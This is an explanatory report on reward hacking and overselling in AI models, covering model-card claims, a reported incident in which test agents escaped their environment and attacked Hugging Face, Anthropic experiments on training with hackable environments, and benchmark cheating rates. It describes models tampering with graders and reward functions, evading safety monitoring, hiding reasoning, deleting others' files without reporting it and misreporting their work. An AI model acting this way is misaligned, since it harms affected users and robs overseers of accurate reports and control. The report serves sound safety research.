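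In its card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as its best-aligned release so far "by a significant margin". Greenblatt, who had not used it, guessed from the published evidence that it oversold its work less but was not a huge improvement. He notes that it still hacked about 20 per cent of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. A fixed set of tests also becomes easier as models improve, so it may miss misbehaviour that appears mainly near the limit of a model's ability.

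OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar claim of progress. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls. Sol is a weak baseline, since Rogero reports that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same software tasks. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts the improvement because OpenAI released the two models close together and may have trained them in similar ways, which is a reason for caution but not a measurement of Astra's behaviour. Astra's good behaviour in tests may also not carry over to ordinary use, since Transformer reports that it is remarkably aware of being evaluated.

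### Models that Anthropic trained to cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack in a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigators had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. Rogero, who cites the METR report, writes that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on their test.

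The following month, Anthropic published an experiment on whether reward hacking during training can lead to behaviour of this kind. It used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that it knew were hackable. Production environments are the tasks and graders that Anthropic uses in real training. Anthropic normally puts considerable effort into preventing and detecting hacks, and it regards the experiment as a plausible picture of a training run without that effort.

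The model learned to hack its training environments and then misbehaved in tests that did not resemble them. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, including one based on the Hugging Face incident, it attacked systems outside the exercise. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in these simulations. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so it could cheat.

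Anthropic found no evidence of other misbehaviour, such as self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. The model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving could not earn a high score. When it did misbehave, its written reasoning was often about satisfying the grader or scoring highly. The researchers warn that normal alignment tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

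An earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, found broader effects. The researchers gave a model synthetic documents about reward hacks and then trained it on production coding environments where such hacks worked. For comparison, they trained a model on the same environments while discouraging hacks. In the first model, misbehaviour rose on all six of their other tests at about the time that successful hacks passed 2 per cent of attempts. According to Rogero's summary, the misbehaviour included deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

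When the training prompt allowed hacking, the model could still learn to hack, but this led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. One explanation is that a hack no longer breaks an instruction, so rewarding it does not teach the model to ignore what people want. Rogero notes that researchers do not fully understand why the technique works, and that later work found gaps in its protection. Anthropic recommends using it alongside other safeguards.

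Anthropic deliberately created the conditions for hacking in both studies. The studies show that rewarding hacks can produce more serious misbehaviour, but not that this happened in any released model. Sabotage of safety research appeared in the 2025 study but not in the 2026 one. The results do not show why, because the models and training differed, and only the 2025 summary mentions preparing the model with documents.

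The 2026 model resembles Greenblatt's description in that its behaviour helped it score well on the task at hand and showed no sign of a longer plan. The two accounts appear to conflict on one point, since Anthropic's model misbehaved when it had a clear grader, while Greenblatt saw the most cheating on tasks that no program could grade cleanly. Both observations would make sense if a model treats any expected reader, such as a user or a reviewing model, as a grader. A direct test would keep the task the same and change only whether the prompt mentions that someone will review the report.

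### How often current models cheat in tests

In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, launched a public tracker of risks from leading models, which includes a benchmark for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

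| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the same rates for the best and worst models. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 per cent for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it lists GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

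Small differences in the table mean little. If each scenario has one variant, a model makes only 125 attempts, so a single hack is 0.8 per cent. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the leading models and those above 50 per cent is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

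Other tests in 2026 produced different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave cybersecurity tasks to three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, and ran each model 475 times. It counted a run as cheating if the model broke a stated rule or went outside the bounds of the task to take a shortcut. All five models cheated in some runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they acknowledged it and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They were less forthcoming than the Claude models in Greenblatt's account.

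*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but only 26.1 per cent when counting legitimate solutions alone. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

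On multi-step tasks with tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found reward hacking rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts on an early version of one programming benchmark. The tests differ in how they define cheating, how hard the tasks are and how many shortcuts they leave open, so averaging their results makes little sense, and comparing models on the same test is more useful.

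These rates also measure something narrower than apparent-success-seeking. A test can count only the hacks defined in advance. Greenblatt's examples often involved no forbidden action, only a report that didn't mention that some of the work was missing. A model could therefore score close to zero on Gray Swan's benchmark and still oversell its work on a long research project.

### Flawed rewards, limited ability or imitation?

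Greenblatt's favoured explanation, flawed rewards, has wide support. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI research non-profit Palisade Research: "We reward them on the basis of what looks good to us". Ladish thinks developers unintentionally encourage lying and cheating this way. Anthropic's experiments are the strongest evidence that rewards can do this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also compares two related models on the same tasks and reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the one with extensive reinforcement learning, exploited flaws substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

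OpenAI traced one harmless habit in its released models to a particular reward. According to Rogero, a reward model built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona scored outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained newer models on some of those outputs, and the habit spread. No developer has published work that similarly traces overselling to a reward.

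Limited ability could explain some of this behaviour. A model that loses track of a long task may mistakenly report work it never did, or fail to recognise that a result is worthless. Greenblatt thinks that lack of skill contributed to several of his examples. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and he thinks this is mostly because it can handle more text at once.

However, some models cheat even when they recognise that they are cheating, so inability to understand the task does not explain their behaviour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models knew their behaviour did not match users' intentions and disavowed cheating when asked. In one of METR's tests, which Rogero reproduces, a model hacked 80 per cent of the time under the original prompt and 95 per cent of the time when asked to use methods the task's designer had probably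 intended.

Models that are equally able to find exploits can also differ in how often they use them unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. Both found about 35 per cent of the exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25 per cent of the cases, while Qwen3 32B exploited fewer than 5 per cent. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often, and AISI found no link among its five models. AISI attributes the differences more to training and alignment than to raw capability.

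A third possibility is that models imitate people. The text they learn from contains plenty of padded reports, invented excuses and stories about cheats. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* shows that a model can learn reward hacking from examples alone, without reward. Fine-tuning on minor hacks raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious consequences from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the model did not have to generalise far. Many standard models also hacked these tasks without this fine-tuning, and Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report something similar on text versions of classic safety puzzles. Released models have usually been through reinforcement learning as well, so these results do not show that they learned to hack from human writing.

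Inoculation prompting gives some indirect support to the imitation explanation. A sentence in the prompt that permits hacking has a sizeable effect on how far the habit spreads, which would be unexpected if rewards simply strengthened actions. Perhaps the model has learned from human writing that people who break rules in one setting often break them in others. But imitation alone does not explain Anthropic's 2026 result, because the starting model had presumably learned from the same text and made no unauthorised attacks until after it was trained on hackable environments.

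The explanations can also work together. A model may learn from human writing to gloss over failure, may be rewarded for it by a weak grader, and may do it when a task is beyond its ability. To measure the grader's effect, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same difficult tasks, scoring one with a grader that checks the work and the other with a grader that reads only the report. Both copies would then do new tasks whose true results the developer knows. If only the copy scored on its reports learned to oversell, the reward would be responsible. If both copies oversold equally, and the model had already done so before this training, imitation or limited ability would be more likely.

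The direction of the errors would help to separate those two explanations. A model that misjudges its work should sometimes report failure after succeeding, and it should repeat its mistake when asked directly. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer doubts about its own work, and the models often corrected themselves when he asked. But the question can itself be a hint, since he noticed that asking a model to look for issues sometimes made it assume there was one. A fair test would ask the same question about work without faults and count how often models report faults anyway.

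In a related experiment described by Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grader prefer. They then tested it where human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This supports the flawed-reward explanation, though only for one model that is now old.

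Reading a model's written reasoning can't reliably replace such experiments. AISI found that models often did not reason about their cheating, and Rogero notes that penalising suspicious reasoning during training can teach a model to hide that reasoning and keep hacking. Greenblatt's forecasts offer a test that outsiders can follow. If overselling disappears from tasks that are easy to check but persists on equally difficult tasks that are hard to check, poor grading becomes a better explanation for it than limited ability.
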